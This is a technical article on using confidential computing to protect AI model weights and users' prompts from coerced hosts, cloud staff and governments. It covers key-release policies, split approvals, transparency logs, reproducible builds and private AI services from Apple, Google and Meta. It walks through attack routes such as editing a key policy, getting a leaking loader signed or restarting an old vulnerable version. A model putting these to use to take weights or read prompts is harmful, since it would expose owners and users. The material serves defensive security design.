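Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner that keeps its encrypted weights and its wrapping key on AWS. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the weights in a storage bucket, find the wrapping key, and edit the key's policy to let the attacker's own account decrypt with it. AWS will then unwrap the data key at the attacker's request. This attack works even if the TEE has no flaws, because it doesn't involve the TEE.

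A compelled administrator can do the same with a legitimate login. The service's logs would show the edit and the request, but the owner would probably read them only after the service had released the key.

A policy can also be too weak from the start. A Microsoft tutorial on releasing keys in Azure uses a policy that requires the VM to run on a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and Azure to consider it compliant. Neither condition identifies the loader. The tutorial separately limits key requests to one VM's account, but an administrator who could install different software on that VM would apparently still get the key. A model owner who copies the example needs to add the measurements of the approved software.

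One defence is to make the policy permanent. Microsoft's *Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-keyvault-keys_4.5.0b6* (2022), a software release note, introduced a setting that prevents changes to a policy. The tutorial's example leaves it off. Turning it on would stop the attack above, as long as Microsoft's software enforces it. But the owner could no longer approve a new loader under the same key, so each update would need a new wrapping key with its own policy. Whoever creates those keys would then have the power that the policy's editor had before.

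### Requiring two of three approvers

The owner can instead divide the power to change the policy. Suppose three approvers work in Ottawa, Oslo and Tokyo, any change needs signatures from two of them, and the local staff have no right to release the key. If the host government wants the service to accept a loader that leaks the key, it needs two of the approvers to sign the change.

| Whom the government compels | What it can do | What still blocks it |
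| --- | --- | --- |
| All the local staff | Copy the encrypted files, run the approved loader, switch servers off | Nobody in the country can change the policy |
| One approver | Get one signature for the leaking loader, and learn the others' plans | The second signature |
| Two approvers | Approve the leaking loader and take the weights | Nothing, unless the third can halt release in time |

The government might try to get the second signature by deception. A compelled approver could present the leaking loader as a routine update, and the law may forbid that approver from warning the other two. Each approver therefore has to check the software independently.

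If all three approvers work for the same company, an order to its head office could reach them all even if they are in different countries, so at least two should work for independent organisations.

There is a technical catch as well. If one engineer runs the computer that counts the signatures, compelling that engineer may be enough. The owner can avoid this by splitting the wrapping key itself, using Shamir's secret sharing. For a two-of-three rule, the owner treats the key K as a number, picks a random number a, and calculates three shares from the line

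f(x) = K + ax (mod p)

where p is a prime number larger than any possible key. The approvers get f(1), f(2) and f(3). One point doesn't determine a line, so a single share reveals nothing about K. Any two do, and from the first two, K = 2f(1) − f(2). With K = 7, a = 5 and p = 11, the shares are 1, 6 and 0, and the first two give 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

*EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose results outsiders can verify, splits a private key across several key servers. Each server releases its share only to a TEE that passes attestation, and the key never exists in one place outside such a TEE. In the example, each approver would run one server. One approver's share would be useless on its own, but anyone who compelled two approvers would get the key without needing a loader that leaks it.

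Splitting the key requires two key servers to be online whenever a model server starts, whereas with signatures alone, the approvers need to act only when the policy changes.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into the availability problem in 2025, when one of its three election trustees lost a key. It had encrypted the results so that all three trustees had to help decrypt them, so nobody could ever read them, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then adopted a two-of-three rule and reran the vote, according to Turner. A model owner could recover from a similar loss by encrypting the weights again, unless it had destroyed its original copy for security.

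The table compares three rules, assuming that each approver is unreachable 5% of the time and, separately, has a 5% chance of being compelled in a given year.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that a government compels enough in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of one | 95% | 5% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single approver on both counts. The risk is probably higher than 0.7%, though, because the calculation treats the approvers as independent, and governments that cooperate closely could compel two of them together.

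The rule also causes delays. In winter, an update that is ready at 17:00 UTC on a Friday can get a signature from Ottawa that afternoon, but the staff in Oslo have gone home. If nobody works at the weekend, the second signature comes from Tokyo at 9:00 on Monday, local time, 55 hours after the update was ready. The owner could pay for weekend cover or wait. Waiting is acceptable for a new feature but dangerous if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

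For this reason, any single approver should be able to halt key release, but restarting it or approving new software should require two. A government that compels one approver could then stop new servers from starting, but the host can already do that. The halt should apply to one site at a time, or a government could use one approver to disrupt the model everywhere. A one-day wait before new approvals take effect would also give the third approver a chance to stop the other two.

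### Stopping key release when coercion is suspected

The owner might suspect coercion because a local manager stops answering questions, or because the release log shows something unexpected, such as a release to a 105th processor in a data centre with 104 servers. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the service to log each release or refusal with the key, the request and the policy version. If the owner keeps these records at home, a compelled host can't erase them.

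Once the owner disables the wrapping key, no new server can get the data key, nor can any server that restarts after erasing its memory. Waiting for old attestations to expire would be too slow on Azure, where Microsoft's signed attestation results stay valid for eight hours.

Servers that are already running are unaffected. They got the data key when they started and don't need to request it again. Even if the loader erased that key, the decrypted weights are still in the GPUs' memory. A host can keep them there by not restarting the machines, and can then attack the hardware for as long as it likes.

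New checks on a running server may miss changes to its software. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a machine's measurements reflect its state when it started, so a later change shows up only after a restart. Microsoft has also demonstrated live migration of an Intel TDX virtual machine, moving it to a different host with its memory intact. The model's owner needs to know whether such a move would carry the weights to another machine without a new key request.

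The owner can shorten the exposure by building a lease into the loader. With a one-hour lease, the loader must get a new signed permission every hour or else erase the weights and stop. If the owner withdrew permission, an honest host's servers would all stop within the hour. But any outage of the owner's service longer than an hour would also shut down the whole fleet.

A hostile host can partly defeat the lease by having the hypervisor pause the machine just before the lease expires, because a paused program can't erase the weights from memory. The loader should therefore get permission again before answering any prompt after a pause. This stops the host from using the model through the loader, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights have been erased.

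Keeping the service offline by default reduces the damage from coercion that nobody has noticed yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "controlled availability" and suggest it for particularly risky models. It is practical if restarts are rare. A fleet of 104 servers that each restart once a month needs three or four key releases a day. The owner could instead group these into one supervised session a week and leave any server that crashes switched off until the next one.

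If the owner has good reason to think that the data key leaked, refusing to release it again won't recover the model. The owner should encrypt later models with new keys and keep those models out of that data centre.

### Who signs on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

An owner that uses a large cloud company doesn't have to build all of this, but must trust that company to do part of the checking. The three largest cloud companies differ in who signs the evidence and who decides whether it is good enough.

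| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs the evidence | AWS | AMD or Intel for the processor, Microsoft for the virtual security chip | For TDX, Intel |
| Who checks it before release | AWS's key service, or a verifier the customer builds | Microsoft's attestation service | Google, Intel, or a verifier the customer builds |
| What the customer takes on trust | AWS's hardware, hypervisor and signing key | Microsoft's software inside the VM, and its verdict | Google's firmware and its list of hosts |

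AWS has the simplest arrangement, since one signature covers both the software and the fact that AWS runs the machine. In September 2025, AWS extended attestation from its small Nitro Enclaves to whole virtual machines (AWS, 2025). Customers can tell the key service to release keys only to virtual machines with the right measurements. According to a presentation by AWS (2026), a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, comes with a formal proof that it keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. The proof reduces the risk from bugs but not the risk from a government order to AWS.

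On Azure, the chip maker's signature mostly covers Microsoft's code. A layer called a paravisor runs inside the confidential VM, beneath the customer's operating system, and supplies a virtual security chip that records the customer's software. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

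Microsoft's attestation service then examines the evidence and signs a verdict, and the key service acts on that verdict. Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether a customer can use another verifier. *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, last revised around 2024, rules it out, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* suggests that other services may work if they use the expected format. An owner should test another verifier before relying on it, because a compelled verifier could approve any software.

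Google gives the customer the most choice of verifier. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the customer can use Google's own service, use Intel's, or build one. Model Vault uses Intel's service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, so the server's operator doesn't judge its own evidence. In June 2026, the certificate company DigiCert also launched a service that independently verifies workloads on Google Cloud (Lagonsin, 2026, *DigiCert launches trust checks for Google Cloud workloads*).

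Google now also lets customers check that an Intel attestation comes from one of Google's machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two new checks. One looks up the processor's unique identifier in a public register of Google's machines, which also lists their locations. The other ties the attestation to one virtual machine, so the host can't substitute an attestation from another. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the register check to its verification software, though it would prefer a standard that any hosting company could adopt.

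Relying on the register still means trusting Google, which could add a machine it doesn't control or give officers access to one it does. The firmware requires similar trust, because Google signs it but does not publish its source code.

None of these services covers the example data centre, which belongs to a local company. The model owner would have to run a verifier at home, perhaps with Intel's and NVIDIA's services as a second check. It could also copy Google's idea by recording each processor's identifier when the servers are installed and releasing keys only to those processors. The host would then have to forge an attestation to start the model on any other machine.

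## Building and updating the protected software when a builder may be coerced

Attestation identifies the loader but can't show that it is harmless, so a government doesn't need to attack a chip if it can coerce someone into getting a leaking version approved.

A user who trusted nobody would have to download the source code of the service and everything it depends on, review it all, compile it, and compare the hash of the result with the attested one. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2023) call this impossible, because critical flaws still turn up in code that has been in use for years, and cloud services often change every week. A deployment therefore has to combine several partial defences.

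### A small loader with readable source

A short program has fewer places to hide a leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty software image, adding only the libraries the loader needs, and auditing those libraries. The loader contains no secrets, so the owner can share its source code. If the owner shares it only with the host, the two can check each other, but users have to trust both. Publishing it lets users check the code themselves or hire someone to do it.

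Reviewers also need to know what the loader accepts, because the model's architecture arrives as encrypted data that they can't see. The traditional file format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can carry program code that runs when the file is opened. If the loader accepted such files, the model owner could include a program that no reviewer had read. The loader should accept only arrays of numbers and a fixed list of operations.

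PyTorch is too large for the parties to review line by line. A small program can limit the damage by decrypting the weights and erasing the data key before any PyTorch code runs, so that limits on outgoing traffic still protect the weights. The program must also stop PyTorch from requesting the key again. On Intel TDX, it can do this by changing a measurement register that software can update at runtime, so that later attestations no longer match the policy. These steps don't protect prompts, which must pass through PyTorch and are short enough to leak despite the traffic limits.

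### Comparing independent builds

Clean source code doesn't help if the builder compiles something else. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for running software in TEEs, warns that an attestation can't reveal this, because it covers only the finished program. The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. The model owner, the host and an independent laboratory each compile the loader and compare hashes. If a government has made one of them add a line of code, that party's hash will differ from the other two parties' hashes.

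This fails if all three use the same tampered compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which a vendor's tools for building enclaves arrived over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network could have altered them.

Few TEE projects have reproducible builds. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 projects and could reproduce only ten. Of the 115, 27 had published both their source and something to compare a build with. The researchers reproduced seven of those from public documentation and three more with help from the developers. More than a quarter of the 115 were academic prototypes, but even among the rest, the researchers could reproduce only 12%.

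The obstacles to reproducible builds were often trivial. One Microsoft framework's hash depended on the name of the folder where Microsoft compiled it. Two other projects generated a new certificate during each build and included it in the measured program, so no two builds could match. Tools that fix every input in advance, such as Nix and Bazel, seem to help. Three of the seven commercial projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system.

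One developer told the researchers that an employee had spent five to six weeks making a project reproducible, which costs little compared with a frontier model. Wilde and colleagues reproduced four builds for AMD SEV-SNP, so another developer was too pessimistic in thinking that confidential virtual machines contain so much software that reproducing them is "virtually impossible". The team reproduced none of the three TDX projects in full, however, so an owner who plans to use TDX should try reproducing the build early.

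An attested build is the main alternative. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) runs the compiler inside a confidential VM. The hardware signs a hash of a document that lists the source, dependencies, tools and finished files, and a verifier checks that signature instead of compiling anything. The operator of the build machine can't secretly add code. The method also works for source that the owner won't publish. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a build that reveals only hashes of the source and settings, alongside the program's measurement. Users can't learn what the code does from such a hash unless someone they trust has read the matching source.

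Attested builds rely on the same chip makers as the TEE that runs the model. Kettle's threat model excludes invasive physical attacks, so the owner should keep the build machine out of the host's data centre.

### Separating the writer, the builder and the approver

If one engineer can write, compile and approve a loader, a government needs to coerce only that engineer. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) describes an update system designed for the case where a state coerces some of the developers. A set number of developers must sign each release, and independent "build verifiers" then compile it themselves before users' software will accept it.

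| Coerced person | Possible sabotage | Who could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer | Hide a leak in the source | Reviewers, if they recognise it |
| Builder | Add code while compiling | Anyone who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash |
| Approver | Sign a version that nobody reviewed | The other approvers |
| Operator of the release log | Show one user a false list of versions | Outside witnesses |

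The programmer is the hardest to guard against. A leak written to look like an ordinary bug can get past reviewers, and later checks won't catch it because they only confirm that the program matches its source.

### One secret version for one newspaper

Suppose the owner has released four versions of the loader, with hashes h₁ to h₄. A government wants to read one newspaper's prompts. It coerces enough people to get a fifth version signed. This version has hash h₅ and copies each prompt to an outside address. The host runs it on one server and sends only the newspaper's traffic there. The newspaper's software confirms that the chip is genuine and the signature is valid, and nobody else encounters h₅.

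A transparency log, which is a public list that its operator can add to but not secretly change, makes this harder. The log combines the hashes in pairs:

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(a, b)

The operator signs the root. The receipt for version 4 consists of h₃, a and the signed root. From these and h₄, the newspaper's software can calculate b and then the root, and check that the result matches the signed root. Receipts stay short as the log grows. A log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes per receipt, or 640 bytes.

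If the newspaper's software requires a receipt, the government has three options. It can leave h₅ out of the log, but then the software will not connect. It can add h₅, but then anyone watching the log will see a version that the owner never announced. Or it can coerce the log's operator into keeping a second log for the newspaper, with h₅ in place of h₄.

The third option is prevented by witnesses, outside organisations that sign a new root only if it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are ten, and the newspaper's software requires seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. A government that can compel no more than three witnesses therefore cannot split the log.

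Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, collected signatures from about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds and combined them into one short signature. The user's software can check it without contacting anyone, which is useful when the host controls the network and could block a query to the log. But the software must count correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a signature-checking library, that let one compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several.

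Witnesses can't tell whether a version is harmless. Judging that takes separate monitors who know what the log should contain, as transparency.dev explains. Monitors can't investigate a version from its hash alone, so Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that the log accept a version only if a copy is stored outside the software provider's control.

A log might also get around a gag order. The law may forbid the builder to tell anyone about the fifth version, but its entry appears in the log automatically. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, argues that full transparency of this kind makes it infeasible to distribute a compelled update covertly. A government that doesn't mind being noticed can still compel the update.

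A monitor who spots h₅ after a day can end the spying on the newspaper, but can't undo a leak of the weights, which would take only one key release. The key-release service should therefore require a receipt, and the one-day wait before a new approval takes effect should start only when the entry appears, so that monitors abroad can object too.

### Logs in use in 2026

Microsoft now runs a public log called Signing Transparency, which covers four of its services. These include two that a model owner on Azure relies on: the attestation service, which checks a machine, and Managed HSM, which holds and releases keys. The log lets the owner see whether Microsoft has changed the software behind these services. Microsoft describes the benefit as "detection over prevention". Verification doesn't yet extend to customers' own loaders.

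Google logs its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026. It calls a digital signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because a thief or an insider can sign something Google never meant to release. Google says any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version will be detectable (The Hacker News, 2026).

Logs for apps are relevant because the app on the user's phone checks the server's attestation. A coerced app maker could send one user an update that skips the check. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, lets users confirm that its Android app matches the published source, but davek notes that Apple's system makes this impossible on iPhones.

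AI services are behind in disclosing what their servers run. Apple logs the server software for its private AI service, but Cohere has so far only announced plans to publish its serving code.

### Updates that the user has to unlock

Logs reveal a forced update, whereas Google's 2018 design for phones blocks it. Phone makers had protected their signing keys by letting very few people use them. Willden (2018) points out in *Insider Attack Resistance* that this exposes those people to coercion, which endangers both them and users' data.

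On the Pixel 2, a security chip guards the keys to the user's data, and updating the firmware that checks the passcode normally requires entering the passcode. Google can force an update without it, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets that decrypt the data. An agency that seized a phone and compelled Google to sign malicious firmware therefore could not use it to decrypt the user's data. The Pixel 3 can install new firmware without the passcode, but *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019) shows that the chip keeps the new firmware in an untrusted "hold" state until the user enters the passcode.

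Google also used the idea in its data centres. *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups* (Kensinger, 2018) describes server chips that guard the keys to phone backups and limit passcode guesses. Updating the chips' firmware erases their contents, so Google can't remove the limit and keep the keys. NCC Group's audit, *Google Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (2018), notes that a chip compromised before Google first loaded the firmware could still undermine every later version.

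A fleet of AI servers can easily adopt the erasing rule. If the loader cannot update itself while running, installing a new version requires restarting the virtual machine, which erases the weights from memory, and the new version must request the key again.

The passcode safeguard is harder to reproduce on servers. A phone has one user, who is usually nearby and owns the secrets, while servers restart at all hours and the people who approve their software may be the ones under pressure. For the weights, the closest substitute is the two-of-three approval described in the previous section. For prompts, a large customer such as a ministry could fill the phone user's role by having its software refuse any new loader until its own engineers accept it. Most individual users would probably accept a new loader without checking it.

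### Patches that can't wait

Updates that fix security flaws put all these checks under time pressure. The automated steps are fast enough, since Nikitin and colleagues needed only about five minutes per software package, mostly to rebuild it, but human review can take days. A coerced builder also has reason to call a leaking version an urgent fix, because reviewers will then check it less carefully.

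Publishing the source of a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before every server is updated. The owner can log the fix's hash immediately, show the source to the independent builders under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the source once all servers are updated. Sigsum, a transparency-log project, lists delayed publication of vulnerabilities among its uses.

How much review to postpone depends on what the flaw exposes. If it exposes only prompts, the owner could install a fix that two independent builders have reproduced and finish the human review afterwards. If it exposes the weights, the owner should immediately stop releasing keys to the vulnerable version and withhold them from the new one until reviewers have read it. Withholding keys may put some servers out of service for a day, but it can't leak anything.

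### Bringing back an old version

Suppose version 5 of the loader has a bug that lets the host read its memory, and the owner releases version 6 to fix it. If the host has kept a copy of version 5 and that version is still on the approved list, the host can start it on a genuine chip, receive the key and use the bug to take the weights. This attack works even when the attestation is accurate and nobody has been coerced. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

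The owner can stop the attack by removing version 5 from the list. Operators may resist, because they like to keep the previous version in case the new one crashes. But servers already running version 5 don't need the key again, so the owner can remove version 5 as soon as version 6 is approved and restart the fleet gradually. If version 6 then fails, the owner has to repair it rather than go back to version 5.

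The service should check each release's security version number as well as its exact measurement. The measurement or the maker's signature has to cover the number so that the host can't change it. A minimum of 6 excludes every older release, including any that the owner forgot to remove. The minimum is not enough alone, because a coerced signer could assign the number 7 to a leaking loader.

The same applies to the chip's firmware. AMD's server chips derive their attestation key partly from the firmware version, so a chip running old firmware can't falsely attest that it is up to date.

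Instead of bringing back version 5, a hostile host could keep it running by never restarting its servers. The owner can refuse to renew those servers' leases, with the limits described in the previous section. Users need their own protection because the host may hide version 6 from them. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose approvals that expire, or receipts proving that a version was still the latest when the log issued them. If the user's software requires a receipt less than a day old, the host can hide an update for at most a day.

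### Closed firmware and reviewers in one country

Even a reproducible loader runs on firmware that outsiders may be unable to inspect. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, note that cloud companies don't always provide attestation evidence for the whole software stack. They also cite national cybersecurity agencies that recommend open-source firmware for confidential virtual machines. Until such firmware is available, the owner can at least approve exact firmware measurements and compare them across sites. A coerced supplier would then have to put its weakened firmware on every customer's machines, or risk someone noticing that one data centre's firmware differs.

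The independent checks give less protection if everyone who performs them answers to the same government. An American owner might use an American laboratory to rebuild the loader and American companies to run the log and most of the witnesses. Local staff in the example data centre still couldn't approve a bad version, but the United States government might be able to compel all of these parties. Rebuilding and witnessing are easy to spread across countries because they are largely automatic, but review is harder because it needs people who understand both security and AI serving software.

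An owner might also hesitate to let reviewers from the host country read the source. The reviewers can't insert a leak, but they could find a bug and pass it to their intelligence service instead of reporting it. Withholding the source offers limited protection, because the host already has the compiled loader and can search it for the same bug.

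## Hiding users' prompts from the company that serves the model

So far the AI company has checked most of the attestations, to protect its weights, but its users have their own reasons to check them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which it had because it stores what people type. A newspaper that hides its prompts from a data centre's staff gains little if the AI company keeps a readable copy that a court or an intelligence service can demand.

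If users want to hide prompts from the company, their own devices have to check the server's attestation before encrypting a prompt for the TEE. They can't rely on the company's key-release service to check the server for them.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an open design from June, is a simple example. As in the release of the weights' key, the server's evidence includes a public key whose private half never leaves the TEE. Intel's attestation service examines the evidence from the CPU and the GPU and signs one token covering both. The user's software then makes three checks:

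1. Intel's signature on the token is valid.
2. The token's contents satisfy a fixed policy, for example that debugging is off.
3. A hash of the server's public key and a one-time number matches the hash in the token, which ties the key to the attested server.

The company's gateway forwards the encrypted prompt but can't read it. Before sending the answer, the server erases the prompt and the "KV cache", the intermediate results a model stores while generating text. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from such caches.

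Attestation took about two seconds on the prototype, which used Intel TDX and one H100. Software can reuse the result for five minutes, and when spread over 100 requests, attestation adds an average of about 22 milliseconds to each. With Llama 3 8B, the wait for the first token rose by a median of 6.7% compared with the same service without confidential computing.

### What Apple removed from its servers

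Apple introduced this kind of service to consumers in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. The original servers use Apple's own chips, and the protected environment is the whole server rather than one virtual machine on it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how little Apple's staff can do with these machines.

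Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and keep no user data. At every restart, they generate new encryption keys for their disks and discard the old ones, so anything left on a disk becomes unreadable. Administrators can't log in, because the servers have no remote shell or debugging mode. The servers also have no general logging tool, and engineers receive only logs and performance figures whose format Apple has fixed in advance and audited.

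A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in a public transparency log. Apple also publishes the compiled software for researchers to examine, but may take up to 90 days after the log entry to do so. If a government forced Apple to release a version that copied prompts, outsiders would see immediately that a new version existed, but they might have to wait three months to find out what it did.

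Apple publishes only part of the source code for Private Cloud Compute, and outsiders can't reproduce its builds. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues therefore reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones. They confirmed that the devices use Apple's protocol and that answers don't depend on a user's earlier requests. But Apple's servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. The device also switches between the local model and the cloud in the background, and no setting restricts it to the local model.

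### Stopping an attacker from steering one user's requests

Apple's threat model includes a sophisticated attacker who has physical access to a server and may extract data from it. Apple tries to make a compromised server useless for spying on a particular person, a goal it calls non-targetability.

This matters under compulsion because a government usually wants the prompts of particular people, and it can tamper with one server much more easily than with thousands. In the earlier newspaper example, the host needed only one leaking server because it could send all the newspaper's traffic there.

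Each PCC request reaches Apple through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. The phone uses a blind-signed token to prove that it's allowed to use the service. Apple signed the token without seeing it, so it can't later tell whose it is. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, then offers a small set of servers without knowing who is asking, and the phone encrypts the request for those servers only.

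Suppose that a fleet has 10,000 servers and that a phone encrypts each request for ten of them, picked at random. (These numbers are invented.) If a government controls a fraction p of the servers and can copy traffic to them, its chance of decrypting a request is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A government that controls one server and can't steer requests to it would read about 0.1% of them. A journalist who sends 20 requests a day would expose one about every 50 days, with no name attached. If the government could steer the journalist's requests to its server, it would read all 20 every day. To read half of them without steering, it would need about 670 servers, and an operation of that size is much harder to hide.

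A government that controlled the load balancer could offer its own servers to all users more often. Apple says a statistical audit of the load balancer's choices can reveal this.

The relay is a weaker point because Apple's relay companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, are both American. The US government might therefore compel one of them and Apple to combine what they know. Using relay companies in different countries would make this harder.

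Prompts can identify the people who write them. Dittmar and colleagues found that a server can link requests from the same device, because each request carries a longer-lived token as well as a single-use one. If one request contains the user's name, an attacker inside the server can link that name to every other request the server received from that device. The researchers also reused supposedly single-use tokens between two and five times.

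### What users can verify in other systems

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its first uses included summarising recordings on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The phone checks much less than an iPhone does. It has a public key for Google's service, and a Google key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts data for a server only if Borg Prime, which manages the work on Google's network, has approved that server's attestation.

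*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) summarises a 100-person-day review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group. The review found strong protection against a rogue administrator, even one who controls the hypervisors. But Google "as a whole organization" could expose users' data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies prompts elsewhere. The review did not cover the AMD-based confidential-computing platform or the phone apps.

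Google builds the TPUs that process the readable prompts, so Anderson and colleagues call its power unavoidable. Their argument holds for the chips but not for Borg Prime. If phones checked attestations against a public log, Google could comply with a secret order only by tampering with hardware or recording the compromised version in the log. In the system NCC Group reviewed, Google could comply by changing software that outsiders can't inspect. The relay would then be the only protection against singling out one user, and the auditors found a timing flaw in it that could identify users under certain conditions. Google replied that traffic from other users makes this difficult.

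Google publishes hashes of its server programs and has promised to let experts inspect the programs and attestations. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* still described the programs as unavailable. The paper's comparison table lists Google as separating the operator from the root of trust, but its text says Google does not, and the NCC Group audit supports the text.

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs, and the app checks their attestations. The security company Trail of Bits audited it and found several ways around the protection:

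- A malicious server could give each user a different encryption key. The key would then identify the user despite the relay. Apple avoids this by publishing its keys in its log.
- Attestations contained no fresh number from the user's device. An attacker who physically extracted a key from one server could therefore have kept using it indefinitely. Meta has fixed this.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds, so they had no good way to detect a back door added during compilation. Meta has made only partial progress on this.

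*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) highlights another of the audit's themes, that a measurement must cover settings as well as programs. If the measurement omits a setting that controls where the program sends data, a compelled company can change that setting and still pass attestation.

OpenPcc moves the root of trust to Intel and NVIDIA and publishes its source, so another organisation could run it. Its client needs work, however. It accepts processors that Intel reports as out of date, which would let a host choose a machine with a known flaw. It also reuses the same key for up to five minutes, so the gateway can tell that several requests came from one user, though not which user. And none of the seven properties the paper uses to compare designs is non-targetability. User anonymity provides part of it, but a gateway could still send all of a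 session's requests to one genuine server with a recording device attached. (A framework called OpenPCC was already on GitHub in November 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), so a buyer should check which one a supplier means.)

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run in Google's data centres rather than on Apple's own hardware. For components that could leak user data, attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all Google Cloud hardware the service uses, and Google can't change the software without Apple's approval. However, a government could still serve an order on Apple, which both approves the software and writes the phone's checks. The service began as a preview, with protections arriving gradually over the summer. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not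 disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, so users could not tell which governments had physical access.

| System | Who checks the server | Whose hardware users trust | What outsiders can inspect | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple PCC on Apple chips | User's device | Apple | Compiled server software and some source | In service |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | User's device | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Apple promises all the compiled software | In preview from the summer |
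| Google Private AI Compute | Google's Borg Prime | Google and AMD | Program hashes and an open-source encryption library | Server programs still closed in June |
| Meta Private Processing | User's app | AMD and NVIDIA | Audit reports, but builds not fully reproducible | In service |
| OpenPcc | User's software | Intel and NVIDIA | Source code | Research prototype |

In all of these systems, the chip that runs the model handles readable prompts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) proposes keeping the readable prompt in a confidential VM that the user controls, while the company's GPUs hold the weights. If E is a list of numbers derived from the prompt and W is a matrix of weights, the VM adds a random mask M and sends E + M. The GPU returns (E + M)W, and the VM subtracts MW to get EW. The VM doesn't have W, so to compute MW it builds M from base rows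 that the GPU has already multiplied by W. In tests, attackers' success rate at reconstructing tokens fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

The GPU can still learn something about the prompt, because it also knows the base rows. Suppose E is (3, 5) and the only base row is (1, 2). The VM multiplies the base row by a secret number, 4, adds the result to E, and sends (7, 13). The GPU can compute 2 × 7 − 13 = 1, which equals 2 × 3 − 5 whatever the secret number is, so it learns that twice E's first number minus its second is 1. Using more base rows hides more of the prompt but gives the VM more information about the weights. The design also assumes that the company follows the protocol, which a company under orders may not do.

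### What an order could still obtain

Even if a system hides every prompt, the company still has records it could hand over. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a similar service for businesses, lists the timing and size of requests and the choice of model among the details that remain visible.

| Target of the order | What the company can provide | What would limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
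| Account data | Names, payments and registered devices | Tokens that don't link an account to its requests |
| Connection records | The time and size of each request, and the model used | A relay in another country, and padding to hide sizes |
| Stored history | Any conversation the service saves outside the TEE in readable form | Encrypting history with keys that only the user's devices hold |
| Future prompts, through a changed server | Little, unless the bad version appears in the public log | A device that refuses unlogged software |
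| Future prompts, through a changed client program | Everything the user types | A client that the user or an independent party builds |

Stored history is easy to overlook because a service can keep users' chats even if the server running the model stores nothing. People expect to reopen last week's chat on another device. If the app saves that chat in an ordinary database, a state can order the company to hand it over without involving the TEE. Apple's security guide also included, by July 2026, an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. Users need to know how long that state lasts and who holds its keys.

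The client program is the most serious weakness for most users. A compelled company could send one person an update that encrypts each prompt correctly for the TEE but also sends a second copy to an ordinary server. The attestation would still be genuine, and the TEE would work as intended. Cohere therefore includes the customer's own client among the things a customer has to trust.

A ministry or a large newspaper could build its own client from published source and have its engineers approve each update. iPhone users can't do this with PCC, because Apple supplies the client and doesn't let other companies' apps send requests of their own.

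### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

An AI company's safety team and a government may both want to read a conversation to find out whether someone is planning an attack. If the company can't read prompts, it can comply with fewer government orders, but it also can't investigate someone who asks its model for help with a weapon.

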